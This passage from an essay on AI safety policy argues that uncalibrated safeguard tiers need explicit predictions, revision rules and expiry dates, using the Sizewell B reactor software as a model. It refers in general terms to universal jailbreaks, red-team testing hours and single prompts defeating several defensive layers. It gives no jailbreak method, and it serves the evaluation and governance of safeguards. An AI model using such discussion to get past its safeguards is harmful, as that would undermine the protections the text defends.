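A single success rules out a system that always fails, and fifty successes make a very bad system unlikely. But the bound never falls below the original claim unless the expert also thinks there is some chance that the system has no faults. That belief might be reasonable for a short, formally verified program, but hardly for a classifier that learned its behaviour from examples.

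The calculation also requires that the demands represent real use and that failures are recorded perfectly. Attackers violate the first condition, so a developer worried mainly about new jailbreaks is still much closer to the top of the table than its clean record suggests.

Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station shows how a regulator can deal with doubt it cannot remove. In the early 1990s, the reactor's emergency shutdown software was required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. The assessors therefore reviewed the whole plant's safety case and found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough for the software, because a simpler hardware system could also shut down the reactor. The regulators accepted that the software met this lower requirement, based on evidence about its development and analysis.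 After the reactor was licensed, extensive testing under realistic conditions supported the 1 in 1,000 figure with high confidence.

The regulators acted before they had the statistical evidence, as defenders of uncalibrated tiers say people must. But they relied on an independent backup and a weaker claim, stated as a number that the later tests could have refuted. Most AI tiers have no such number. AI developers also have to be careful about what they count as an independent backup, since one stolen password or clever prompt may defeat several layers at once.

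### What an uncalibrated tier can claim

The National Academies observed in 2007 that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim of dependability has to be explicit. A developer with an uncalibrated tier can justifiably say which protections were active on which version of a model, and why it expects them to work. It can report how skilled the testers were, how many hours they spent attacking the protections, and what they achieved. It can also say that it judged the protections' benefits to outweigh their drawbacks. It cannot say that the tier keeps the risk of catastrophe acceptably low, or that it has reduced harm by some amount, because it has no evidence about either.

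Even a modest claim about a tier is of little use if no result could count against it. At present, a year with little harm can be taken as proof that a tier works, and a year with more harm as a reason to make it stricter. Stating a prediction would prevent this, and Anthropic's forecast of how often highly effective public jailbreaks would be available is a good start. The prediction should also be one that would probably fail if the stricter tier were no better than the tier below. Anthropic thought universal jailbreaks were easy to find before ASL-3, so a correct prediction that fewer than one in ten skilled testers would find one within 40 hours would be evidence that the new tier was an improvement.

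A revision rule sets out in advance what the developer will do when results are bad. Existing policies do not specify this. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that developers may update their policies as they come to understand the risks better, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for updates as the company's processes and legal requirements change. Neither reason ties a change to a particular result. OpenAI announced its August rewrite only after a breach, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported.

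A developer that expects four filter failures a month could adopt a simple rule, committing to an outside review after any month with ten or more. If the failures are independent and the rate stays at four, chance alone would trigger a review about once in ten years. If the rate doubled, the first review would typically come after three or four months, and if it tripled, three months out of four would trigger one. The developer should also make a matching rule for loosening protections, because otherwise each tier will collect measures that nobody has a reason to remove. That rule could apply, for example, when a trial shows that a filter blocks many legitimate requests and stops almost no attacks.

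Expiry dates deal with outdated tests. A test from May is weak evidence about attacks in December, particularly now that UK AISI has software that generates universal jailbreaks. A developer's claim that its safeguards are sufficient could lapse after six months, or sooner if the developer changes the model or the filters, unless new tests support it. The safeguards should stay on after the claim lapses, since switching them off would put the public at risk because of the developer's delay. But the developer could no longer cite the old tests as grounds for releasing another model.
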